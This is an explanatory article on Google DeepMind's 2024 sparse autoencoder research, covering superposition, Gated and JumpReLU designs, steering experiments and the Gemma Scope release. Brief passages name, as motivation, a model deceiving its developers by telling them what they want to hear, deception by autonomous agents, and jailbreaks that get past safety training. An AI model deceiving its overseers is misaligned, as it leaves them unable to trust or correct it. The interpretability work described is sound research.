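# Google DeepMind's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders and Gemma Scope

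## What a sparse autoencoder is and why the team chose it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a larger one into parts that a person may be able to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, began applying SAEs to language models in 2023. In 2024, SAEs became the main focus of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda. That year the team published two new SAE designs and released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 language models.

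### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In some layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept. Some do, but many others respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and when it fires, they can't tell much about what the model has detected in the text.

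The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in full. It assumes that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with each other. When one is active, its near neighbours look slightly active too. This interference stays small as long as few features are active at once, as is the case in ordinary text. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope* (31 July 2024) gives the example of a passage about omelettes, which involves eggs but probably not relativity.

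Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still gives the explanation and adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones.

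Bricken and colleagues tried training models without superposition but gave up because removing it doesn't stop a neuron from responding to several features. Suppose four features never occur together and each predicts a different next token. If a single neuron fires for only one of them, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. The remaining option was to take an ordinary model and separate its activations into features afterwards.

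### The baseline design of late 2023

The DeepMind team started from two papers that appeared within weeks of each other, one by Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, and the other, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023). The team's baseline sparse autoencoder, defined in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), closely follows Anthropic's.

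The SAE takes in an activation x of n numbers and has M internal units, called latents, with M much larger than n. Its first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each latent is active:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b_dec from the activation, compares the result with M learned patterns (the rows of the matrix W_enc) and adds a bias to each score. The function ReLU then turns every negative score into zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from whatever is left:

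x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. The decoder multiplies every direction by the strength of its latent, sums them and puts the offset back. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small over a large set of activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a constant λ, and it pushes the SAE to use few of them. Researchers would prefer to penalise the *number* of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The decoder's directions must also have a length of exactly one. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the latents weaker and the directions longer.

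In an example with invented numbers, the activation on the token "king" is x = (3, 1.2, 1.6), the offset is zero, and the SAE has four latents, each with an encoder pattern equal to its decoder direction.

| Latent | Direction | Score against x | Bias | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| royalty | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| male | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| eggs | (0, 1, 0) | 1.2 | −2 | 0 |
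| relativity | (0, 0, 1) | 1.6 | −2 | 0 |

Eggs and relativity get a score only because their directions overlap with "male". This is the interference described above, and the biases filter it out. The decoder then computes 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6), which rebuilds the activation exactly from two latents. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. Royalty, eggs and relativity, at strengths of 3, 1.2 and 1.6, would rebuild the same vector just as well, but at a loss of 0.58, so the penalty favours the shorter description. (It also favours making both active latents slightly too weak, a bias called shrinkage.)

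The team judged its SAEs by two main numbers. L0 is the average number of active latents per token; in the example it is 2. Loss recovered measures how well the reconstruction can stand in for the original. Researchers run the language model with x̂ in place of x, see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token, and compare that damage with the damage from replacing the activation by zeros:

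loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect SAE and 0% for one that always outputs zeros. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024) describes an SAE trained on the older model GPT-2 XL, with about 60 of its 131,072 latents active at a time. Inserting this SAE raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while zeros raised it above 10, so loss recovered was around 97.5%. The percentage is flattering because zeros raise the loss so much that an increase of 0.18 looks tiny in comparison. By August the team was using the plain rise in loss as its primary measure. Neither number measures whether a person can make sense of the latents.

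The 2023 papers had encouraging evidence on that point from very small models. Bricken and colleagues worked on a model with a single layer and 512 neurons, and looked closely at 4,096 latents from one SAE. Cunningham and colleagues used two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had GPT-4 describe each latent from text on which it fired, then tested how well a language model could use the description to predict where else the latent would fire. SAE latents beat individual coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions on this test, but the lead narrowed in deeper layers and had almost disappeared by the last. The scores were also not high in absolute terms. The first five latents from an early layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

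Mathematicians already had stronger methods for this kind of problem, which is known as dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues tried several and chose the cruder SAE, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a powerful algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access. Lewis Smith, a member of the DeepMind team, called this "an important concern" in the April update. Smith wrote that the aim was to find the features "that the model actually uses", which is hard to measure and hard to train for directly.

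### What the team hoped for

Before SAEs, the team had tried and failed to trace, neuron by neuron, how a language model recalls facts. In a July 2024 talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda summed up that project's conclusion as "Oh God, superposition, that's a nightmare", and said that SAEs might allow much more progress. The larger motive was safety. Nanda argued that nobody knows how to read a model's reasoning, so nobody can distinguish a model aligned with its developers' aims from one that outputs what they want to hear.

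An SAE is unsupervised, so nobody has to say in advance what to look for. Google DeepMind credited this with turning up "rich structures that we did not predict", and it is an advantage for anyone worried about forms of deception that no one has thought of yet. A linear probe, the simpler alternative, is a classifier that learns from labelled activations, so somebody has to name the concept and collect examples of it first. With an SAE, researchers do the interpretation afterwards, by reading the passages on which a latent fires and guessing what they share. One latent in the announcement fires on "hot cakes", "knock their socks off" and "hit the nail on the head", and apparently has to do with idioms. The loss function does not reward latents for being understandable. Nanda said the hope was that training for sparsity alone would happen to find an interpretable decomposition, if one exists.

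The team's public statements in 2024 were cautious from the start. In April, Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Scaling was a natural worry after 2023. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recall "a major concern" at Anthropic that a method proven on a one-layer model might not work on state-of-the-art ones. Nanda and Arthur Conmy wrote in the April update that they were uncertain how much interpretability research, including SAEs, would help AI safety. They added that this research was "not currently very useful for downstream applications", unlike training on human feedback or testing for dangerous capabilities. Finding safety-relevant features was probably out of reach in the small models they were studying.

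In that month's Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that their work did not depend on the superposition hypothesis being true. They argued that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful for studying and altering a model even if it missed some non-linear part of the model's computation. This is a sensible fallback, but if the latents need not be the model's own features, the case for them rests on what people can do with them.

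In mid-2024, Nanda considered SAEs promising but unproven. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, a personal reading list, Nanda ranked them among the field's most promising tools and wrote that if they are as useful as their supporters think, they should beat existing methods "in a fair fight" on at least some real tasks. In the July talk, Nanda called it "really good validation" that switching a latent on could steer what a model writes, but wanted to find out whether SAEs do what researchers think they do "before we go too hard on this".

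In *Gemma Scope*, the paper that accompanied the August release, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote that SAEs might help detect and fix hallucinations (a model's confident falsehoods), debug unexpected behaviour, and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. But they also called SAEs "still an immature technique".

Nanda wrote the paper's closing list of 25 open problems, and two groups of them bear directly on whether the investment was sound. In the group on real-world tasks, where SAEs were to be "compared to fair baselines", Nanda asked whether they could detect or fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. He also asked how SAEs compare with steering vectors, an older method that needs fewer resources and changes a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. The group called "Red-teaming SAEs", about deliberately looking for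 their faults, began with "Do SAEs really find the 'true' concepts in a model?" Nanda also asked there how robust the claims of interpretability were, and whether SAEs learn combinations of independent features because a combination is sparser, as they had in toy models.

The rest of the list was closer to ordinary science:

- how much an SAE misses, given that wider ones capture features that narrower ones leave out, and why one broad latent breaks up into several finer ones as the SAE grows;
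- which algorithms a model has learned, for instance how Gemma 2 2B does addition;
- what fine-tuning changes inside a model, and what happens when a model reasons step by step;
- how SAEs could handle features that lie on a circle or are spread over several layers.

The team had built and released its tools before it could answer the first question on either of the two critical lists.

### A bet, and a doubt from inside the team

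In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, published on 20 August 2024, DeepMind safety researchers Shah, Farquhar and Dragan listed three "big bets" from the previous year and a half. One was mechanistic interpretability, which is broader than SAEs, "as a potential enabler for both frontier safety and alignment goals". They wrote that the interpretability researchers had lately "focused deeply" on SAEs.

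Smith applied the word to SAEs themselves that same month, in a personal essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith argued that because so much of the field's talent was now going into SAEs, researchers should be clear about "the exact bet we are making". The essay separates two claims that people often conflate. The weak claim is that networks represent many things as directions, and Smith thought the evidence for it was good. The strong claim is that a network does nothing except manipulate such directions. If that were true, and each direction had a single meaning a person could grasp, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

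Smith doubted this for several reasons. A program may use a counter to track how often it has repeated a step. The counter matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so if a model had a similar feature, reading the texts that activate it would not reveal its role. Making an SAE larger can also make its features less informative. If a model represents coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, a large enough SAE may learn all nine combinations instead of the six underlying features. Some knowledge may also have no corresponding feature. A chess-playing network might follow the rule for how a knight moves through a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, without any single direction that represents the rule.

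Smith still thought that the weak claim and superposition together were probably enough to justify working on SAEs, and continued to do so. In a later review of the essay, Smith said that the title should have stated that the strong hypothesis *is* wrong, and that the original wording had been a hedge "to avoid writing a post entitled 'here's why SAEs are doomed'".

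## The April 2024 experiments and the Gated sparse autoencoder

On 19 April 2024 the team published its first progress report, a set of short write-ups that Google DeepMind said "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper". They included first steps, replications and failures, and the team expected some of the claims to turn out wrong. A full paper on 24 April introduced the Gated SAE, which removes a bias that the L1 penalty causes in the baseline design. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues later presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

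### Steering GPT-2 XL with one latent

The progress report opens with an attempt to put an SAE to practical use by changing what a model writes. In 2023, Turner and colleagues had used a steering vector to make GPT-2 XL produce angry text. They ran the model on "Anger" and on "Calm" and took the difference between the activations just before layer 20. They then added this difference to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, while the model continued a sentence beginning "I think you're".

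Conmy and Nanda wanted to know what such vectors consist of. They used the SAE from the earlier example of loss recovered, the one that reconstructs GPT-2 XL's residual stream at layer 20. It was not very good, because most of its latents were dead, meaning they almost never activated. But the strongest latent on the last token of "Anger" was clearly about anger, judging by the texts that activated it and the output words it made more likely. It supplied 16% of the total latent strength on that token. They discarded everything else and added only this latent's direction.

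They then counted how many continuations contained a word from a list of anger-related vocabulary, and measured how much the added vector worsened the model's predictions on ordinary text. Adding the vector at greater strength produces more anger but also worse predictions, so they varied the strength and plotted one measure against the other. The single latent gave a better trade-off than the published vector. The word count is a crude measure, since one continuation that began "I think you're a fool" was scored as a failure.

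The result mattered to the team because an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations. Its latents could mark clusters in the data, such as angry text, without the model using those directions. They could also be directions that only raise the probability of certain output words and play no other part in the computation. Google DeepMind took the steering result as evidence that SAEs can find "causally meaningful intermediate variables in the model". The result is evidence against the first possibility, since adding a direction that the model ignores should not make the text angry. It is weaker evidence against the second, because this latent makes anger-related words more likely and the test counted anger-related words. The sample continuations also used the latent at just over 30 times its strength in the SAE's reconstruction, which is far from normal operation.

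The results for the wedding vector were messier. Turner and colleagues' vector is the difference between the model's activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The SAE split it into latents that were mostly interpretable but very low-level: two for "wedding(s)", one for plurals, one for the ending "-ly", and several for the spaces that padded the prompts to equal length. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the latents that looked relevant, the new vector steered much worse than the original. Using all the latents from both prompts came closer to the original's performance, with worse results at medium strengths and slightly better ones at small and large strengths.

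Subtracting the top three or five latents active on the *negative* prompt drastically improved the steering. These latents seemed to concern the word "constantly", and Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting them helped so much. The clearest improvement came from using the SAE to remove two of the space directions from the original vector.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, examined such problems in Gemma 2 2B, using a steering vector for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction). Of the latents active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones. Much of a steering vector therefore consists of things to subtract, which an SAE cannot express because it allows no negative strengths. The SAE also gave almost the same answer for the steering vector as for a vector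 of zeros, because steering vectors are much shorter than normal activations and the encoder's biases outweigh them. Conmy and Nanda had avoided both problems in the wedding reconstruction by encoding the two prompts separately and subtracting afterwards, as Mayne and colleagues also propose. Even so, the result did not quite match the original vector.

Later comparisons have not shown a general advantage for SAEs in steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports much better results with SAE latents than an earlier benchmark found, but prompting the model still works better. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a benchmark on making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. A vector made from differences between average activations scored 84.5 out of 100, while the same method applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. According to the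 survey, the benchmark doesn't isolate the cause of the gap.

### Keeping the dictionary and discarding the encoder

An SAE has to learn a dictionary of directions and choose which of them to use for each activation, and how strongly. The encoder makes that choice in a single step. Lewis Smith tested how much this hurts performance by taking the dictionary of a trained SAE, discarding the encoder and solving for the strengths again for each activation. The team named this inference-time optimisation.

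The task is to find strengths α, none of them negative and at most k of them above zero, that minimise ‖x − Dα‖², where D is the dictionary. An exact solution is out of reach for dictionaries this large, so Smith used gradient pursuit, an approximate algorithm from 2008. It begins with the whole activation unexplained and repeats these steps k times:

1. Compare every direction in the dictionary with the part of the activation that is still unexplained.
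2. Add the best match to the set of directions in use.
3. Adjust the strengths of all directions in the set to reduce the error, and replace any negative strength with zero.
4. Subtract the new reconstruction from the activation to find what is still unexplained.

At a given number of active latents, this generally recovered much more of the model's loss than the SAE encoders did. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the shortfall as a tradeoff for speed, since an encoder computes its answer in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) likewise says that the encoder can miss better sparse descriptions.

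More surprisingly, Smith found that among SAEs trained with different L1 penalties on a one-layer model, the best dictionary came from one with an L0 of 99. Even when limited to 20 latents per token, this dictionary gave better reconstructions than an SAE trained to use about 20. The pattern also appeared when Smith kept the encoder and set all but its strongest latents to zero, and the team saw similar results in larger models. The team suggested training SAEs at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability, then reducing the number of active latents.

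*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) later offered a likely reason. In a toy model with five features, two of which were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents blended features that tended to occur together, even though training had started from the correct solution.

A reader of the progress report suspected that inference-time optimisation gained its accuracy from meaningless adjustments to weak latents. Smith replied that it also beat a version that kept the encoder's choice of latents and re-solved only their strengths, so it must also be choosing better latents, at least for reconstruction. Smith inspected a few by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but had made no systematic comparison. For one latent Smith plotted, inference-time optimisation and the encoder agreed closely when it was strongly active and hardly at all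 when it was weakly active.

### Dead latents, toy models and automatic explanations

Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on dead latents. A ReLU passes no training signal to a latent that is off, so one that stops firing may never recover. The team's usual remedy, resampling, periodically resets dead latents to describe activations that the others reconstruct badly. Anthropic had proposed ghost grads, an extra loss term that gives dead latents a training signal, but it did worse than resampling in the team's tests. Rajamanoharan noticed that each dead latent got a far stronger signal when few others were dead. He saw no good reason for this, so he multiplied the term by the fraction of latents that were dead. This made ghost grads about as good as resampling on models up to Pythia-2.8B, but the team saw no compelling reason to switch.

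Smith looked for small test cases in which the true features are known, with mostly negative results. The networks from *Toy Models of Superposition* were too easy because SAEs usually recovered their features perfectly. Results also changed abruptly at the true number of features, which the team had never seen so cleanly in a language model. Smith also tried Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind language models). Every variable in such a model is known, but the model has no superposition, and attempts to add some tended to change the computation. Smith came to doubt that superposition is natural within a single task, because all the variables are in use together and would interfere.

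Tom Lieberum tried using Google's Gemini Ultra for the automatic scoring that Cunningham and colleagues had done with GPT-4. Gemini explained one latent that the researchers had failed to explain, though they said they had tried for only 30 seconds. It did best on latents that respond to single tokens, so the team worried that such scores might favour SAE designs that learn only simple latents. The team used human raters for the Gated SAE.

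### Why the L1 penalty makes latents too weak

Take an SAE with a single latent and an activation of length 1 that points exactly along the latent's direction. A strength of f = 1 would rebuild it perfectly. But training minimises

(1 − f)² + λf

and the minimum is at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE settles on f = 1/2. Its loss is then 0.75, compared with 1 for the perfect reconstruction. This is shrinkage. It brings no gain in sparsity, since the latent is active either way. In the earlier "king" example, where λ was 0.1, it would reduce the ideal strengths from 3 and 2 to 2.95 and 1.95.

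The baseline encoder both detects which latents are active and estimates how strong they are. Detection needs a penalty, because otherwise too many latents would fire, but the same penalty distorts the estimates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore split the encoder into two paths:

f̃(x) = 1[π_gate(x) > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

π_gate(x) = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

The expression in square brackets is the gate, which equals 1 for each latent with a positive gate score and 0 for all others. The ReLU expression estimates each latent's strength. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each estimate by the corresponding gate value, which keeps the estimate if the gate is 1 and sets it to 0 otherwise.

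Two complete encoders would give the SAE 50% more parameters. To avoid this, the two paths share their weights:

(W_mag)_ij = exp(r_mag)_i · (W_gate)_ij

Both paths compare the activation with the same patterns. They differ only in their biases and in a scaling factor for each latent, so a Gated SAE with M latents has only 2M more parameters than the baseline.

The training loss has three parts, for reconstruction, sparsity and an auxiliary task:

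L(x) = ‖x − x̂(f̃(x))‖² + λ‖ReLU(π_gate(x))‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate(x)))‖²

The reconstruction term makes the SAE's actual output accurate, and it no longer competes with a penalty on the strengths. However, it cannot train the gate, because a step function is flat on both sides of its jump and passes back no gradient. The sparsity term applies the L1 penalty to the gate's positive scores, before the step turns them into zeros and ones. By itself, this term would close every gate to bring the penalty to zero. The auxiliary term prevents this by also training the gate scores to reconstruct the activation, as the latents of an ordinary SAE would. These scores are still subject to shrinkage, so the auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder. Training can then fit the gate to the dictionary without distorting the dictionary to fit the shrunken scores.

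In the discussion under the announcement, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks complained that the auxiliary term optimises for good reconstruction from the gate, which nobody especially wants. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replied that this task was already known to train ordinary encoders to detect active latents reasonably well, and that a better task might exist. The extra pass through the decoder also increases the compute needed for each training step by up to 50%.

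### The gate as a threshold

With shared weights, the two paths amount to one encoder with an unusual activation function. For a single latent, write ρ for the scaling factor exp(r_mag) and leave out b_dec. The strength path computes z = ρ(w_gate · x) + b_mag, and the gate is open when w_gate · x + b_gate > 0. Multiplying that condition by ρ, which is positive, and adding b_mag − ρb_gate to both sides gives

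z > θ, where θ = b_mag − ρb_gate

The latent's strength is therefore ReLU(z) when z is above θ, and zero otherwise. This function is called JumpReLU. The team's next SAE design trained θ directly.

Nanda used a toy case in the paper's appendix to explain why a threshold helps. Suppose interference from other features mostly gives scores below 1, while the real feature scores around 2. An ordinary ReLU can filter out the interference only by subtracting 1 from every score, which turns the 2 into a 1. Doubling the result would restore the 2 but turn a score of 2.5 into 3. A threshold at 1 removes the same interference and leaves higher scores unchanged.

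### How much better the Gated SAE was

The team compared the designs on three language models: GELU-1L, which has one layer, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the larger two it trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of both kinds of sublayer, attention and MLP (the sublayers that contain the neurons), at several depths. To make up for the extra training cost of the Gated SAEs, it gave the baselines 50% more latents. At many sites the Gated SAE still needed only about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. These are three of the SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B:

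| SAE | Total latents | L0 | Loss recovered | Rise in model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 196,608 | 46.4 | 97.95% | 0.35 |
| Gated | 131,072 | 15.6 | 97.70% | 0.39 |
| Gated | 131,072 | 29.3 | 98.62% | 0.23 |

The paper claims an improvement at every site, although its appendix mentions one exception among the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma-7B. At layer 6 of Gemma's residual stream, only 5% to 39% of the baselines' latents were alive, while most of the Gated SAEs kept over 90% alive, so the baselines' extra latents can't have helped much there. The layer 20 comparison is fairer, because 99.9% of that baseline's latents were alive.

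Shrinkage all but disappeared. The team measured it with a number γ, which is 1 when reconstructions have the right size on average and lower when they are too small. The layer 20 baseline scored 0.874, and the two Gated SAEs scored 0.997 and 1.016. (Marks found an error in the original formula for γ, but correcting it did not change the overall picture.)

To test interpretability, five people rated 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and seven rated 192 from Gemma-7B, half from each design. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which SAE had produced them, and rated whether each had an explanation as no (0), maybe (1) or yes (2). Rajamanoharan et al. disclose in the NeurIPS version that every rater was an author or a colleague. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and p = 0.060. The team concluded that the two designs were comparable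 and did not claim that the Gated SAE was more interpretable. The difference came mainly from MLP outputs, where it was 0.40. On the residual stream it was −0.07, slightly favouring the baseline.

### Where the gain came from

To test whether fixing shrinkage alone would be enough, the team took trained baseline SAEs for GELU-1L, froze their directions and learned only a new scale and bias for estimating the strengths. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs of the same width. The L1 penalty must therefore also have led the baseline to worse directions, which rescaling cannot repair. Allowing the auxiliary term to change the decoder made the Gated SAE worse, as expected if the penalty worsens directions. Giving the two paths entirely separate weights also made it slightly worse.

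When Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced both encoders with gradient pursuit, an inference-time optimisation method, they found that Gated dictionaries had a "small but real advantage" at most sparsity levels. But the best baseline dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. Much of the Gated SAE's improvement therefore seems to come from how well its encoder uses the dictionary.

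Rajamanoharan and colleagues list further limits. Baseline SAEs tend to have many barely active latents that raise L0 and contribute little, so cheap pruning after training might close some of the gap. The jump in the activation function also causes problems for integrated gradients, a method for tracing a model's output back to its causes, because it relies on slopes and cannot register a sudden jump. Like all work on SAEs, theirs assumes that the model's computation is largely sparse and linear. In the NeurIPS version, they add that interpretable latents may correspond only weakly to the directions that matter causally in the model, or to those useful for tasks such as steering. They did not test either correspondence.

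## JumpReLU sparse autoencoders and the Gemma Scope release

The Gated SAE amounted to a single encoder with a threshold, but the team trained that threshold indirectly, with an L1 penalty and an auxiliary task. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues removed both, training the threshold directly and penalising the number of active latents instead of their strength. The paper came out in July, and at the end of that month the team announced Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all use this design.

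### A threshold instead of a lower bias

The new SAE is the baseline design with JumpReLU in place of ReLU:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z · H(z − θ)

Here z is a latent's pre-activation, the value the encoder computes before the threshold determines whether the latent is active. H is the step function, which equals 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Each latent has its own positive threshold θ.

Suppose a latent has a pre-activation of 0.2 on one token because of interference from other features, and 1.5 on another token, where the latent's own feature is present.

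| Activation function | Output for 0.2 (noise) | Output for 1.5 (signal) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| ReLU with the bias lowered by 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

As in Nanda's toy case, only the threshold removes the noise and leaves the signal alone.

### Training through a step

The loss has only two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂(f(x))‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The second term counts the active latents, so it equals λ times the sum of H(π_i(x) − θ_i) over all latents, where π_i(x) is the pre-activation of latent i. Researchers had wanted to use this penalty all along. But θ appears only inside step functions, so it gets no gradient, which was also the problem with the Gated SAE's gate. In the example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.51 changes neither output, and the loss stays the same.

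Averaged over a large dataset, however, the loss does change smoothly. Raising θ slightly switches the latent off on the few tokens whose pre-activations lie just above the old threshold. Each of those tokens saves λ in penalty and usually adds some reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the resulting gradient:

∂E[L]/∂θ_i = (E[I_i(x) | π_i(x) = θ_i] − λ) · p_i(θ_i)

I_i(x) = 2θ_i d_i · (x − x̂(f(x)))

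The factor p_i(θ_i) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, d_i is the latent's decoder direction, and I_i(x) is the extra squared error from switching the latent off on a token right at the threshold. In the simplest case, a single latent reconstructs its activation perfectly when it is on. Switching it off at the threshold then adds an error of θ², so the gradient is (θ² − λ) · p(θ). Training raises the threshold when θ² is below λ and lowers it when θ² is above λ, so the threshold settles at θ = √λ. With λ = 0.25, this gives the threshold of 0.5 in the table.

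To estimate this gradient from a batch of data, the team used a straight-through estimator. This is a substitute derivative that the programmer supplies for the backward pass of training, while the forward pass keeps the real step. For a batch of N activations, it gives

(1/Nε) Σ (I_i(x) − λ) · K((π_i(x) − θ_i)/ε)

K equals 1 for pre-activations within ε/2 of the threshold and 0 for all others. If ε were 0.1, only tokens with pre-activations between 0.45 and 0.55 would contribute to the estimate, so neither token in the example would. The team used a much narrower window, ε = 0.001, after rescaling all activations to a mean squared length of one. A wide window biases the estimate, while a narrow one makes it noisy. Lieberum and colleagues report that when the estimate is noisy, the thresholds can fail to train at all, and the SAE never becomes sparse.

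The L0 penalty gives no gradient to the encoder and decoder weights, so only the reconstruction loss trains them, and the penalty controls sparsity through the threshold alone. This removes the cause of shrinkage, because the penalty no longer pushes feature activations down. The same method works for other discontinuous penalties. For example, replacing the sparsity term with λ(‖f(x)‖₀/L0_target − 1)² trains an SAE to a chosen L0.

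### The comparison with Gated and TopK

The main competitor was the TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced that June. It keeps the K highest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 exactly, but every token gets the same number of latents regardless of how complex the text is, and finding the top K requires a partial sort.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, each with 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens of training data. They covered the residual stream and both kinds of sublayer at layers 9, 20 and 31. At equal L0, the JumpReLU SAEs raised the model's loss less than the Gated ones did, and they matched or slightly outperformed the TopK ones. They also had few dead latents without resampling, whereas around 40% of latents were dead in the original Gated design at layer 20. JumpReLU SAEs take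 less compute to train than the other two because they need neither an auxiliary task nor a sort. The team called JumpReLU "a mild improvement". It published results for only one language model, though it said that early experiments on the Pythia models looked very similar.

To compare interpretability, the team picked 81 SAEs covering three designs, three sites, three layers and three sparsity levels (an L0 near 20, 75 or 150). Five people each rated one latent from every SAE, for a total of 405 ratings, answering yes, maybe or no to whether it mostly had a single meaning. The three designs got similar answers, but with only five latents per SAE, the study could have missed a small difference.

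The automated test was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Gemini Flash, one of Google's smaller models, explained and scored the latents much as GPT-4 had done for Cunningham and colleagues, using the same passages for both steps. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but scores varied far more among individual latents than the averages did. A JumpReLU SAE with random weights scored markedly worse but still clearly above zero, so some of the score doesn't depend on what an SAE learns.

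Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that "it is unclear how well these measures correlate to the attributes of SAEs" that make them useful in practice, and asked for tests on tasks such as circuit analysis and model control. Others later raised similar doubts about reconstruction. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says reconstruction loss "may not be a great proxy" for the tasks researchers care about. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that the standard plots of fidelity against L0 wrongly imply that any sufficiently low L0 is equally valid. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data they had built.

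### Latents that fire too often

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be less interpretable, but they were rare. Even in the least sparse SAEs, they made up under 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents out of 131,072. They account for a larger share of the SAE's activations than that percentage suggests. Seventy latents that each fire on a tenth of all tokens add 7 to L0, and all the SAEs in this comparison had an L0 below 100.

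The L0 penalty allows this because it depends only on the *average* firing frequency. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs as much as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a modified penalty that makes frequent latents more expensive:

λ Σ ω_i(1 + ω_i/ω₀)

Here ω_i is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, and ω₀ sets the frequency at which the extra penalty becomes important. With ω₀ = 0.1, the latent that fires half the time adds 3λ to the penalty, while the 500 rare ones together add about 0.5λ.

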